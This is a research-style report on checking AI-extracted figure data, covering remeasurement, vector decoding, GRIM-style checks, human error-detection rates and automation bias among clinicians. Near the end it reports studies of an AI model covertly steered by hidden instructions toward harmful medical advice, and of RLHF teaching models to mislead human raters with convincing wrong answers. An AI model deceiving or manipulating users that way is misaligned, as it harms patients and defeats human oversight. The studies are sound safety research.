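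A careful second measurement reveals imprecise readings, values that the model rounded to a tick mark, and most misread axes. It also reveals swapped groups if the reviewer finds each bar by its label rather than by looking for one of about the right height. But a reviewer who works through the table row by row will never measure a bar that the model left out, because it has no row. To find omissions, the reviewer has to start from the figure and look for each mark in the table.

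Someone who misunderstands the chart will misread it with any tool. A user who selects a linear scale for a logarithmic axis repeats the model's mistake. He et al. give another example, in which an imagined researcher digitises stacked bars of accepted and rejected conference papers. When the researcher clicks on the top of the upper segment, the software returns the height of the whole stack. If 30 accepted papers sit on top of 50 rejected ones, the result is 80. A model that made the same mistake would also return 80, so comparing the two readings would not reveal the error.

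When two readings disagree, someone has to find out which is wrong. Reviewers remeasured PlotGround's 1,205 draft questions and passed 131 to another reviewer, either because their reading was more than 2% from the proposed answer or because they couldn't identify or read the target. That reviewer dropped 86 and kept 45, some with a corrected answer. Such disagreements are easier to settle if the extraction was saved. Carstensen notes that WebPlotDigitizer and two similar packages can store a record of an extraction so that others can reproduce it.

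How long this takes depends mostly on the number of points. Polak and Morgan cite research in which extracting the data from one plot took up to 15 minutes on average, so the researcher's 100 figures could take 25 hours. The person who digitised time-series graphs in under four minutes each would need about six hours at that rate.

### Reading coordinates stored in the file

Vector figures don't need to be measured, because they consist of drawing instructions, such as "draw a line from this point to that one", with coordinates that software can read directly. A raster image, such as a photograph or a screenshot, consists of pixels, and their size limits how precisely anyone can read it.

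Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, work out how accurately values can be extracted from vector figures. Converting a stored coordinate to a value takes the same arithmetic as converting a pixel position, but the coordinates are far more precise. Matplotlib, the Python plotting library, writes marker positions in its PDF files to ten decimal places. Calibration limits the accuracy because tick labels are rounded, so a tick labelled "0.5" may not be at exactly 0.5. Sun and Xiao estimate the resulting error at 0.01% to 0.1% of the axis range, or three to four significant figures. When they compared decoded figures with the deposited data, the median error was about 0.09%. Their program tries a linear and a logarithmic scale for each axis and keeps the one that fits the ticks better. If neither fits well, it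 reports that it couldn't calibrate the panel.

This precision can matter for a conclusion. The 2022 paper known as Chinchilla, on how to divide computing power between a language model's size and its training data, reported a confidence interval only about 0.001 wide for one exponent. Other researchers later argued that the interval was far too narrow. Chinchilla did not provide the data points behind one figure as a table, so Sun and Xiao decoded all 115 of them from the vector file and refitted the curve. Their interval was about 0.045 wide, close to the critics' result, and because the points came from the vector file, imprecise digitising could not explain the difference from the original interval.

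Vector files can also contain marks hidden behind others. In the user study for *ChartDetective* (2023), Masson, Malacria and colleagues had people extract data from vector charts by dragging chart elements into a table. Participants needed less than four minutes per chart, even for some charts with thousands of points. At that rate, one hundred charts would take under seven hours. The tool also recovered hidden points, and its relative error was 78% lower than that of methods that work from pixels. Sun and Xiao's program runs automatically, but they give no timings.

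Many published charts are not vector graphics. Masson and colleagues found that 38% of 5,855 charts in the proceedings of a large conference on human-computer interaction were vector graphics. They cite another count of up to 70% across leading computer science conferences. Sun and Xiao describe vector figures as the default in physics, astronomy and computer science papers written in the typesetting system LaTeX. The PlotGround figures came from biology preprints as TIF images, which consist of pixels, so a biology researcher may have to look for a vector version in the PDF and may not find one.

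Sun and Xiao add a check that amounts to a very strict overlay. Their program redraws the recovered data with the same plotting library and compares the drawing instructions for markers, lines and ticks with those in the original file. They regard a match as proof that the recovered data are the data originally plotted. But the comparison leaves out all text, including legends and tick labels. The table with treated and control swapped would therefore pass. So would a table in which every value is ten times too large because the program read ticks of 10, 20 and 30 as 100, 200 and 300. Multiplying both the data and the axis by ten leaves every coordinate unchanged. A match proves that the shapes are right, but a person still has to check the text.

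### The authors' own table

If the authors deposited the data behind a figure, the researcher can check extracted names as well as numbers against the data, which exposes swapped groups, omitted rows and wrong scales along with imprecise readings. Using the data is also faster. In the PlotGround test, a coding agent took an average of 51 seconds to answer a question from the tables and 139 seconds from the figures. At 51 seconds each, 2,000 lookups would take 28 hours one after another, but they can run unattended, and several can run at once.

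It is hard to find the right cell and repeat whatever the authors did to the number before they plotted it. One PlotGround figure ranks groups of related genes by the strength of the statistical evidence for them. For one group, the table gives an adjusted p-value of 5.27 × 10⁻⁹, and the chart should show its negative base-10 logarithm, 8.28. If the table had listed both raw and adjusted p-values and it was unclear which the chart used, the check could have produced a false mismatch or a false match. Zhang and colleagues discarded panels with that problem and panels where they couldn't tell what the authors had normalised the data against.

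The table and the figure can also disagree. This group's bar stops at about 7.7, which corresponds to a p-value almost four times as large as the table's. The bar wasn't cut off by the edge of the chart, because it would then have reached the axis limit of 8. In another figure, one genotype's survival curve is the first to fall to zero, but the deposited records show that about 2% of those animals were still alive on day 28 and that a different genotype had died out. Swapped labels in the published figure could explain this, but Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause.

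The eight figures with such discrepancies came from 1,205 draft questions, a rate of about 0.7%. The true rate may be higher, because the pipeline had already dropped the questions with the largest mismatches. Other test collections also contain faulty tables. Carstensen found errors in the reference data of eight charts in ChartX, including columns of data that the chart didn't show. He checked charts where several models' answers differed from the reference answer, so other charts may also contain errors.

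The readings from GPT-5.6 Sol, the most accurate model in the PlotGround test, matched the figure rather than the table in all eight cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest using models to flag such inconsistencies for people to review. At present, most flags would be false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol misreads about 12.5% of values by more than 5%, so if 0.7% of the figures disagree with their tables, only about one flag in twenty would point to a real discrepancy.

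When the figure and the table disagree, the researcher can ask the authors which value to believe, or run her analysis with each value and see whether the result changes. She can't find out which is right by measuring more carefully.

### Values that cannot be right

Users can catch some errors without the figure or the table, because the extracted values break a rule that the true values must obey. A survival curve shows the share of a group still alive, so it can stay level or fall but never rise. If the model returns 0.82, 0.74 and 0.79 for three successive months, at least one reading is wrong, although the rule can't be used to identify which. Zhang and colleagues applied this rule to the values they rebuilt from deposited data. Shares of a whole must add up to 100%, apart from rounding, so slices of 46%, 31% and 13% point to a misread or missing slice. In a box plot, the median must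 lie between the quartiles.

A script can apply such rules to all 2,000 values in seconds, once somebody has recorded which rule applies to which figure. It can also look for suspicious patterns, such as the same value in several consecutive cells. One practitioner interviewed by He and colleagues had noticed that models often repeat values this way.

These rules catch gross errors but miss plausible ones. If the names of two survival curves are swapped, both curves still fall, and a pie chart with swapped labels still adds up to 100%. A carelessly written rule can even cast doubt on a correct value. In the PlotGround chart with labels from 0 to 4 and a bar of 4.99, a rule that rejects values above the last label would catch the models that answered 20, 30 or 40, but it would also reject the right answer and accept the most common wrong one, 4.

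*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduced a way to check averages of whole numbers in published psychology papers. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means". Answers on a scale from 1 to 7 are whole numbers, so their total is too, and their mean must equal a whole number divided by the number of people.

In an example from Octym's *The GRIM test* (2026), a company blog post, a paper reports a mean of 5.19 for 28 people. Multiplying the two gives 145.32, which can't be the total. The nearest possible totals are 145 and 146, and they give

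145 / 28 = 5.18 and 146 / 28 = 5.21.

No set of 28 whole-number answers has a mean of 5.19. *GRIM*, in the documentation for the R package scrutiny, explains that the same reasoning works for percentages. Among 28 people, four make up 14% and five make up 18%, so a reported 16% is impossible.

A failed test shows that something is wrong but not what. The mean may be right and the number of answers wrong. If one of the 28 people skipped the question, for example, 27 answers totaling 140 give a mean of 5.19. Passing the test is weak evidence that a mean is right. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so an arbitrary wrong mean has about a 28% chance of passing. With 100 people or more, every mean with two decimals is possible, so the test can't catch a wrong one.

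scrutiny's *GRIMMER basics* describes an extension to standard deviations, which can catch a standard error listed in the wrong column. Take five whole-number scores with a mean of 3.00. The smallest standard deviations they can have are 0, 0.71, 1.00 and 1.22. If the true standard deviation is 1.22, the standard error is 1.22 / √5 = 0.55. Listed as a standard deviation, 0.55 is impossible.

Both tests work better on numbers that a model copied from a paper's text or tables than on numbers it read from a chart. Suppose a bar shows the average number of offspring for ten animals. The average must be a multiple of 0.1, so every reading is within 0.05 of a possible value, and a test that allows for that much reading error can't reject any reading. The same rule can still help correct a precise reading. If the true average is 4.7 and the reading is off by 0.39% (about 0.02), the typical error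 for a coding agent that measures pixels, rounding to the nearest tenth recovers the exact value. With a 5% tolerance, any tenth from 4.5 to 4.9 remains possible.

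## How many errors human reviewers find

Even with overlays and scripts, the researcher has to compare many values with the figures herself, and she will miss some errors. To measure how many errors people miss, experimenters either plant errors in the work or use flawed work from a task whose right answer they know.

### Copying and extracting data

Much of the evidence on copying data by hand measures how often people make errors rather than how often they find them. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled error rates from medical papers published between 1978 and 2008. When one person typed data from a structured form into a database, 0.29% of the fields were wrong. When someone had to find the information in a patient's medical record, the rate was 6.57%, and individual results ranged from 0.7% to almost 28%. Reading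 values from figures is more like the second task, because the reader has to find the right mark and interpret it before typing anything.

In double entry, two people type the same forms separately and a third resolves the differences. The pooled error rate for this method was 0.14%, about half the rate for single entry. The two rates come mostly from different studies, few of them controlled, and Garza and colleagues note that different ways of counting errors can change a rate by a factor of two or more. The rates therefore don't prove that double entry catches half of all typing errors. The worst results differed much more than the averages, with 650 errors in 10,000 fields for single entry and 33 for double entry.

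*An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug for intestinal worms, recommends double entry as far better than checking entries by eye or reading them aloud. The advantage holds whatever the typist's skill, and even if one person types everything twice. This is probably because software finds the differences between the two versions, while a person checking by eye has to notice them. Garza and colleagues cite error rates of 16.4% to 30% for human inspection in other fields.

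Even double entry can miss errors, because both typists can misread the same digit. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* describes four study sites that each entered more than a million fields. Double entry exposed errors in 22,479 of 1,058,853 fields at one site (2.12%) and in 212 of 1,432,503 at another (0.015%). A supervisor confirmed and corrected these errors, and the paper reports a final error rate of 0% for every site. That rate means only that no known disagreements between the typists remained.

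People make errors more often when extracting data for systematic reviews than when typing. *Evaluating Data Abstraction Assistant, a novel software application for data abstraction*, the protocol for a trial of extraction software, cites a study that found an error rate of about 30% when one person extracts the data, regardless of experience. The study counted any small discrepancy from the reference standard, so many of these errors may have been harmless. In the protocol's own pilot data, however, less experienced people made more errors. Numerical results had the most errors. So if the researcher reads a bar in a chart differently from the model, she can't assume that she is right.

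The work of the Immune Epitope Database resembles her task more closely. Its staff copy experimental results from immunology papers into structured records, and a second person reviews the records. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* analyses these reviews for 97 papers, 72 of which had problems in their records. The reviewers raised 192 issues, of which 102 were mistakes, 74 were omitted data, and the rest were typos and duplicates. About half of the mistakes and omissions were major, such as a missing experiment or a wrong outcome.

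The 74 omissions show that a reviewer who goes back to the source can find missing rows. But the detection rate is unknown, because nobody knew how many problems the records contained. If the reviewers found 60% of the problems, the records originally contained 320 and 128 remain. At 90%, about 21 remain.

### Spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) summarises nine experiments on finding errors in spreadsheets, with more than 1,000 participants in total. On average, participants found 60% of the errors. In laboratory studies, people building spreadsheets alone made errors in 3.9% of cells.

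These two figures complicate the claim that checking is easier than producing. Checking may take less time, but people are much less reliable at noticing a wrong cell than at filling one in correctly. Review still helps. If 4% of the cells are wrong and a reviewer finds 60% of those, 1.6% remain wrong. The trouble is that many cells often feed into one total. If 100 cells do, and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in the chain is

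1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰ = 98%.

After the review, the chance that the total is wrong is still 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰ = 80%, even though the reviewer has removed most of the errors. This matters less for an average of 2,000 values, because one small error hardly changes the result. Panko adds that reviewers tend to overestimate what they have achieved, because they know only about the errors they fixed.

Detection rates vary widely between kinds of error. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reproduces results from Warren Anderson's 2004 master's thesis. Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and asked 65 people, with an average of almost seven years of spreadsheet experience, to look for them. They found 37% of the errors overall. The table gives some of the individual errors.

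| Planted error | Share of people who found it |
|---|---|
| Formula omits a variable | 58% |
| Formula covers the wrong range of cells | 57% |
| Formula adds the wrong cell | 42% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% |
| Formula sums values that it should not | 17% |
| Number stored as text | 15% |
| Year 2000 date problem | 2% |

Two thirds of the participants missed the typing error, which is the error most like a misread bar in a chart. A wrong number in a column of numbers looks normal unless it is far too large or small. The number stored as text can look exactly like a real number on the screen, but software tools found this error 82% of the time.

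Panko warns that people rarely detect omissions, yet Anderson's participants found the omitted variable more often than any other error. Both can be right. A reader who knows what a formula should calculate can see that a variable is missing, because the rest of the formula is there to read. When the model skips a bar, the table has no entry for the reader to check.

Anderson's errors were planted, and people may behave differently with accidental ones. Aurigemma and Panko tested this with 44 spreadsheets that business students had built from a written description of a company. Each task had one right answer, so the researchers could count the errors, 97 in total. Other students each inspected one spreadsheet, knowing that it might contain errors. They found 54 of the 97, or 56%, which is close to the 60% average for the experiments Panko summarises.

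Most of the 97 errors were planning errors, meaning that the student had the wrong calculation in mind before typing anything. Reviewers found 48% of these and 69% of the execution errors, in which the student had the right calculation in mind but entered it incorrectly. To spot a planning error, a reviewer has to work out independently what the cell should contain. The standard error that treats values from one figure as independent is also a planning error, because the script correctly carries out the wrong plan.

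### Experience, speed and second reviewers

More experience with spreadsheets doesn't seem to help much. Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes a 1993 experiment in which people found 56% of the errors on average. Experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner than inexperienced ones but found no more errors. Qualified accountants found slightly more than business students. Knowing the subject may therefore help more than knowing the software, although one small difference between accountants and students is weak evidence for this.

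For program code, the estimates are lower and less consistent. Panko estimates that a single inspector finds 20% to 40% of errors, while Aurigemma and Panko estimate 40% to 60%. Both say that software companies inspect code in teams because of this low rate. Aurigemma and Panko say that an inspector can cover only 100 to 200 lines an hour, and that detection falls rapidly above that rate. At that pace, a 400-line analysis script takes two to four hours to read, and *Thinking is Bad* (2008) recommends stopping after about two hours.

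Adding reviewers helps more than using more experienced ones. In a 1999 experiment that *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) describes, people working alone found 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet, and groups of three found 83%. The spreadsheet had only about 20 different formulas, and the inspection took roughly 45 minutes. Participants found a smaller share of the errors in cells with longer formulas.

The groups' discussions apparently added nothing beyond the combined lists. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the results of people who had worked alone into every possible trio, and these trios found an average of 81% of the errors. It says the 1999 groups also gained only from pooling their members' individual findings. The researcher could therefore ask two colleagues to check the same figures separately and then merge the three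 lists, without arranging a meeting.

If each reviewer finds 63% of the errors, and what one misses has no bearing on what the others miss, three reviewers together should find 1 − 0.37³ = 95%, but the groups of three found only 83%. Some errors are hard for everybody to find, so a third reviewer is likely to miss many of the errors that the first two missed.

### Peer review

Peer reviewers usually see a finished paper and not the files behind it, so their position is much like that of a user who reads only a model's written conclusions. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*, tested 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. The reviewers received the same three papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors planted in its methods. On average, they found 2.58 of the nine major errors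 in the first paper (29%), 2.71 in the second (30%) and 3.0 in the third (33%).

Individual reviewers varied widely. *Keep calm and carry on* reports a standard deviation of 1.9 major errors for the first paper. A reviewer one standard deviation below the average found fewer than one major error, and a reviewer one standard deviation above it found between four and five. An editor with only one report can't tell whether the reviewer caught few of the errors or many.

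These rates may understate what the reviewers noticed, because a reviewer who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to keep looking. In an earlier experiment described in *The Peer Review Process*, a paper contained eight planted errors, and no reviewer reported more than five. One of those reviewers later wrote to Times Higher Education that he had told the journal the paper was probably unpublishable, listed three fatal flaws and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted a fuller list. The experiment would have counted him as missing at least five errors. Geekweek raises the same problem in its report on a 2026 preprint in which language models reviewed the 2008 papers, pointing out that nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error.

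Early stopping can't explain everything, however. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers who rejected the papers reported more errors than those who didn't. If early stopping were the main cause, the reviewers who rejected a paper should have reported fewer, since they could stop once they had a reason to reject it. The error that reviewers caught most often was biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments that undermines its main comparison. Over 60% of those who rejected the papers identified it, compared with less than 40% of those who didn't.

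Training made little lasting difference. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), the same team's earlier report on the trial, the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, against 2.13 in the untrained group. Six months later the advantage had gone. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials, including this one, with 616 reviewers, and found no effect of training on the quality of their reports. The trials' results differed, so a modest benefit remains possible. In the *BMJ* trial, reviewers spent just under two hours on a paper whether or not they had been trained.

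Giving reviewers a narrower task may help more. According to *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature*, ordinary peer reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies were real, so the low rate isn't an effect of planting errors. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to use a tool for checking how completely a trial report describes what was done. These researchers, who had less experience but knew exactly what to look for, were more likely to detect inadequate reporting than the journals' usual reviewers.

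Published papers also contain errors that reviewers let through. *The present and future of peer review* cites research finding that 18% of statistical results in psychology journals were reported incorrectly. Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers* describes a study that used an AI tool to count objective errors, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in NeurIPS conference papers. The average rose from 3.8 per paper in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, though some of the errors the tool flagged may be false alarms. Neither figure gives a detection rate, because nobody recorded how many errors reviewers had removed before publication.

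A paper's conclusion also affects how many errors reviewers find in it. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a summary from an association of science editors, describes an experiment with 210 reviewers and two versions of one trial report. The versions differed only in whether the treatment worked or made no difference, and reviewers detected more errors in the one that reported no difference. The researcher should expect to catch fewer errors in her pooled estimate if it comes out the way she hoped.

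### Rare errors are easier to miss

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images for a target miss a larger share of targets when few of the images contain one. One plausible reason is that people who keep finding nothing spend less time on each image. As models improve and errors become rarer, people who check AI-generated work may also find a smaller share of the errors that remain.

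Suppose the researcher's 2,000 values contain 250 errors, about as many as the best model in the PlotGround test would make at a tolerance of ±5%. If she finds 60% of them, she corrects 150 and misses 100. Now suppose a later model makes only 40 errors. If she finds only 40% of them because errors are rarer (an invented figure, for illustration), she corrects 16 and misses 24.

The final data are much better in the second case, and would be even if she checked nothing, since 40 errors are fewer than 100. But the full check takes almost 17 hours with either model, and she finds about nine errors an hour with the first model and about one with the second. After an hour of correct values, it is hard to keep checking each bar as carefully as the first one.

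The size of this effect for figure extraction is unknown. Comparing a number with a bar is a different task from searching an image for an object, because the checker knows where to look. Still, the rarity effect is a reason to suspect that planted-error experiments overstate detection rates. Each of the *BMJ* papers contained 14 planted errors, and Anderson's spreadsheet contained 15. Reviewers who find several errors early have good reason to keep looking. At the West African site with the fewest errors, by contrast, only about one field in 6,800 was wrong. Double entry could still expose those errors because software compares every pair of entries the same way, however many it has already compared.

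### From human errors to a model's errors

No participants in these experiments checked values that a model had read from figures. The table shows how many of the 250 errors would remain if the measured rates also applied to that task. It also includes two proofreading rates that Panko reports for simple and more complex spelling errors.

| Task | Errors found | Errors left out of 250 |
|---|---|---|
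| Spreadsheets, groups of three (*Sarbanes-Oxley*) | 83% | 43 |
| Proofreading, simple spelling errors (Panko) | 81% | 48 |
| Proofreading, complex spelling errors (Panko) | 66% | 85 |
| Spreadsheets, one person, average of nine experiments (Panko) | 60% | 100 |
| Spreadsheets, one person, natural errors (Aurigemma and Panko) | 56% | 110 |
| Peer review, one reviewer, first paper (Schroter and colleagues) | 29% | 178 |

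The peer-review rate probably underestimates how well the researcher would check the bars in the figure, because she has the figure in front of her and a specific question about each value, whereas the *BMJ* reviewers had to judge a whole study from its description. Peer review is a better comparison for checking the choice of statistical model, and there she has no strong reason to expect to do better than 30%.

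How many errors reviewers find depends as much on the mix of errors as on the task. A person glancing at the bars will find nearly all of a model's errors if most are misreadings by a factor of ten, but few if most are readings 6% too high, however good that person is at spreadsheets. A single detection rate for "human review" would hide this difference. Anderson's average of 37%, for example, covers errors that 58% of people found and one that 2% found.

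Planted errors make the comparison even harder, because whoever plants them chooses the mix. Aurigemma and Panko show how misleading that choice can be. In earlier tests, software that flags suspicious cells caught an average of 27% of Anderson's planted errors, and the best tool in another test scored 84%. On the students' natural errors, two such tools produced only 5 useful flags in 970 opportunities, or about 0.5%. They suggest that earlier experimenters had mostly planted the kinds of errors that the tools could detect. The students mostly made planning errors, which may leave nothing for software to detect.

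That comparison doesn't fully test the tools, because the students used only the flagging functions, and some of these programs also draw maps of a spreadsheet's structure. Aurigemma and Panko discuss a study of 50 working spreadsheets from businesses, in which such maps and automatic tests found most of the errors that the inspectors recorded. But the inspectors spent little more than three hours on each spreadsheet, and nobody knew how many errors they had missed. If they missed most of the planning errors, the tools found a much smaller share of all the errors than the study suggests.

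Planting errors seems to distort the results less for people, and it can make the detection rate either too high or too low. The 56% rate for natural errors is close to the 60% average but well above the 37% for Anderson's errors, some of which were obscure. An experimenter who plants errors in extracted data could easily make them too obvious, by adding a zero to some values, or too subtle, by changing values by 3%. In either case, the detection rate would be accurate for the planted errors but misleading about the errors the model makes.

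Participants in such experiments also know they are supposed to look for errors. A researcher who opens a finished analysis to learn what it concludes has a different goal, and she may catch a smaller share of the errors than a student who has just been told that the spreadsheet might be wrong.

Trials in which people check a model's extraction don't show how many errors the reviewers found if they report only the accuracy of the final data. Gartlehner and colleagues reported 91.0% accuracy after a person had verified what the model extracted, so about 9% of the items were still wrong. If the model alone had been 70% accurate, the reviewers would have corrected 21 of every 30 errors, or 70%, but if it had been 91% accurate, they would have corrected none. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of the data before and after the review, which also has to show how many correct values the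 reviewers changed to wrong ones.

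## Why people accept wrong AI output they could have caught

A reviewer can miss an error because she can't find it or because she doesn't check carefully. Suppose a bar in a chart ends at 4.99 and the model's table lists it as 4. If she measured the bar herself, she would write down 5, but she sees the 4, glances at the bar and moves on. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it as carefully as one could. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, traces the idea to aviation research. It says fluent, confident language may strengthen the bias, though none of the studies it covers tested this directly.

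People may also accept wrong output because they can't recognize the error. A researcher who has never heard of clustered data will accept the script's standard error, which is too small, however carefully she reads the code. She would need training or a statistician to catch that error, whereas she could catch the misread bar just by looking.

### Separating the two in an experiment

An experimenter can tell automation bias from inability by having the same people judge the same cases with and without wrong advice. People may remember a case they have already seen, so the experimenter can leave several weeks between the two rounds. Alternatively, half the participants can judge one set of cases with advice and a second set without, while the other half do the reverse.

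Suppose the researcher reads 100 bars on her own and gets 90 right (the numbers are invented). When she sees a wrong value next to each bar, she rejects 60 and accepts 40. She would have misread about 10 of those 40 bars anyway, so seeing the wrong values accounts for the other 30. An experiment that only showed her the wrong values would find a detection rate of 60%, but it couldn't show whether she accepted the rest because she lacked skill or because she didn't take enough care.

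Many experiments compare people given wrong advice with people given right advice, rather than with people working alone, which makes the harm look larger. If someone scores 90 alone, 98 with right advice and 60 with wrong advice, the gap between right and wrong advice is 38 points, but the wrong advice lowered the score by only 30.

Even the better study design can't show whether a user failed to check the chart or checked it and was swayed by the number they had been given. When a bar ends between two gridlines, the user has to estimate its value, and a number beside the bar can pull that estimate towards the number.

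### Doctors who receive wrong advice

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where experimenters can use cases with known answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that also measured their accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice made a right decision ten times as likely (presumably in odds, since a probability above 10% can't grow tenfold). Wrong advice reduced accuracy significantly below the unaided level, so some people got cases wrong that they would otherwise have got right.

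*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
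|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were right, so those scores were of little use in predicting how differently they would handle wrong ones. However, because the comparison is between right and wrong advice, the drop for inexperienced readers may partly reflect an inability to catch the errors. The ten correct suggestions at the start resemble the first few values the researcher checks and finds accurate before beginning to trust the rest.

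In the preprint *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested deliberately wrong AI advice on 225 physicians from 42 countries. The physicians made a series of diagnostic and treatment decisions on cases from neurocritical care, their field of expertise. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one that made it steer them towards correct options and one that made it steer them towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

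Physicians made a harmful choice at 49% of the targeted decisions when the model steered them towards harm, compared with 2% when it steered them correctly. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. When steered towards harm, 190 of the 225 physicians made at least one harmful decision, and experience did not clearly reduce the risk.

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, gives the two rates as 49.4% and 2.0% and says that only two physicians detected the manipulation. Two physicians did report suspecting systematic steering, but more noticed something unusual about the AI. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions, 141 reported nothing unusual, while the other 49 reported something unusual but had still made at least one harmful choice.

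The 47-point difference compares good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how the physicians would have done alone. The 83% suggests that most of the decisions were within their ability, though good advice probably raised it. The bad advice was also meant to mislead them, whereas misreading a bar is an accidental error, so 49% is probably too pessimistic for the researcher's figures.

Wrong advice can also do harm when people are free to ignore it. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a trial in which physicians could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 participants had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. One group received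 error-free recommendations from GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI has since replaced, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

The group whose ChatGPT recommendations included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole loss came from the three cases with errors, where it would have been about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger. The course may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison, and the errors still lowered trained participants' scores.

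Asking people whether the AI misled them doesn't seem to help much. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, found that AI helped medical students most where their own accuracy was weakest, but the students didn't appear to reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence.

Some of this deference may have little to do with the advice coming from an AI. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a radiologist.

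### Harmful advice accepted, sound advice ignored

Harmful AI advice has also ended up in patient records at working clinics. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from 16 primary care clinics in Kenya, where the record-keeping software included a model that advised clinicians. A panel of physicians found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters, and 67 of these (58%) appeared in the final record. But in 118 encounters, the final record no longer contained a risk that was in the clinician's first notes. The records can't show what the clinicians would have written without the model, and some may already have planned the harmful treatment.

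Clinicians also ignore good advice. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomised trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had flagged something in the clinician's notes as possibly wrong or harmful. They rated 92% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions unjustified.

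*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a classifier could barely do better than chance at telling apart notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help and notes by those who didn't. This is some evidence against wholesale copying in ordinary practice. But copying would be hard to detect if the chatbot mostly wrote what the physicians would have written anyway, and the comparison doesn't show what they did when the chatbot was wrong.

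Suspicion of all AI output is a poor remedy, because suspicious reviewers also change correct values. Medical Economics describes research in which human double-checking significantly lowered performance on tasks where the AI alone outperformed people. It also reports that roughly 75% of studies on the topic find that people distrust and override algorithmic advice, even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

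Suppose the researcher corrects 150 of the model's 250 errors but also replaces 5% of the 1,750 correct values with wrong ones. She adds about 88 errors, so her review removes only about 62 overall. Now suppose a better model makes 40 errors. If she corrects 16 of them but replaces 2% of the 1,960 correct values with wrong ones, she adds about 39 errors, and the data end up with about 23 more errors than before her review.

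Doctors may also have a legal reason to follow an AI's advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* describes an experiment in which people judged a fictional physician who had accepted or rejected an AI's recommended chemotherapy dose, and whose cancer patient came to harm. As the title indicates, following the advice can reduce the blame. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research showing that doctors who disagree with AI run a greater risk of losing a malpractice suit. A doctor worried about liability may therefore accept an AI's advice even after spotting the error in it.

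### Training on human approval

Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If the raters can't spot an error, this training rewards a convincing wrong answer as much as a right one. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) tested the effect on small models. People had a few minutes to judge the models' answers to reading questions and programming tasks. They approved wrong answers more often after the models had been trained this way, by about 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming, although the models had become no better at the tasks. The effect could be quite different for current models or for reviewers with more time.

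*Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that models can lead people to worse decisions through language alone. Its tasks are modelled on clinical decisions but leave out much of what happens in a real clinic. The paragraphs that interpret the pooled estimate contain much more language that could persuade a reader than a column of extracted values does.

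### Explanations that make checking cheaper

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that a model's explanations of its answers don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer.

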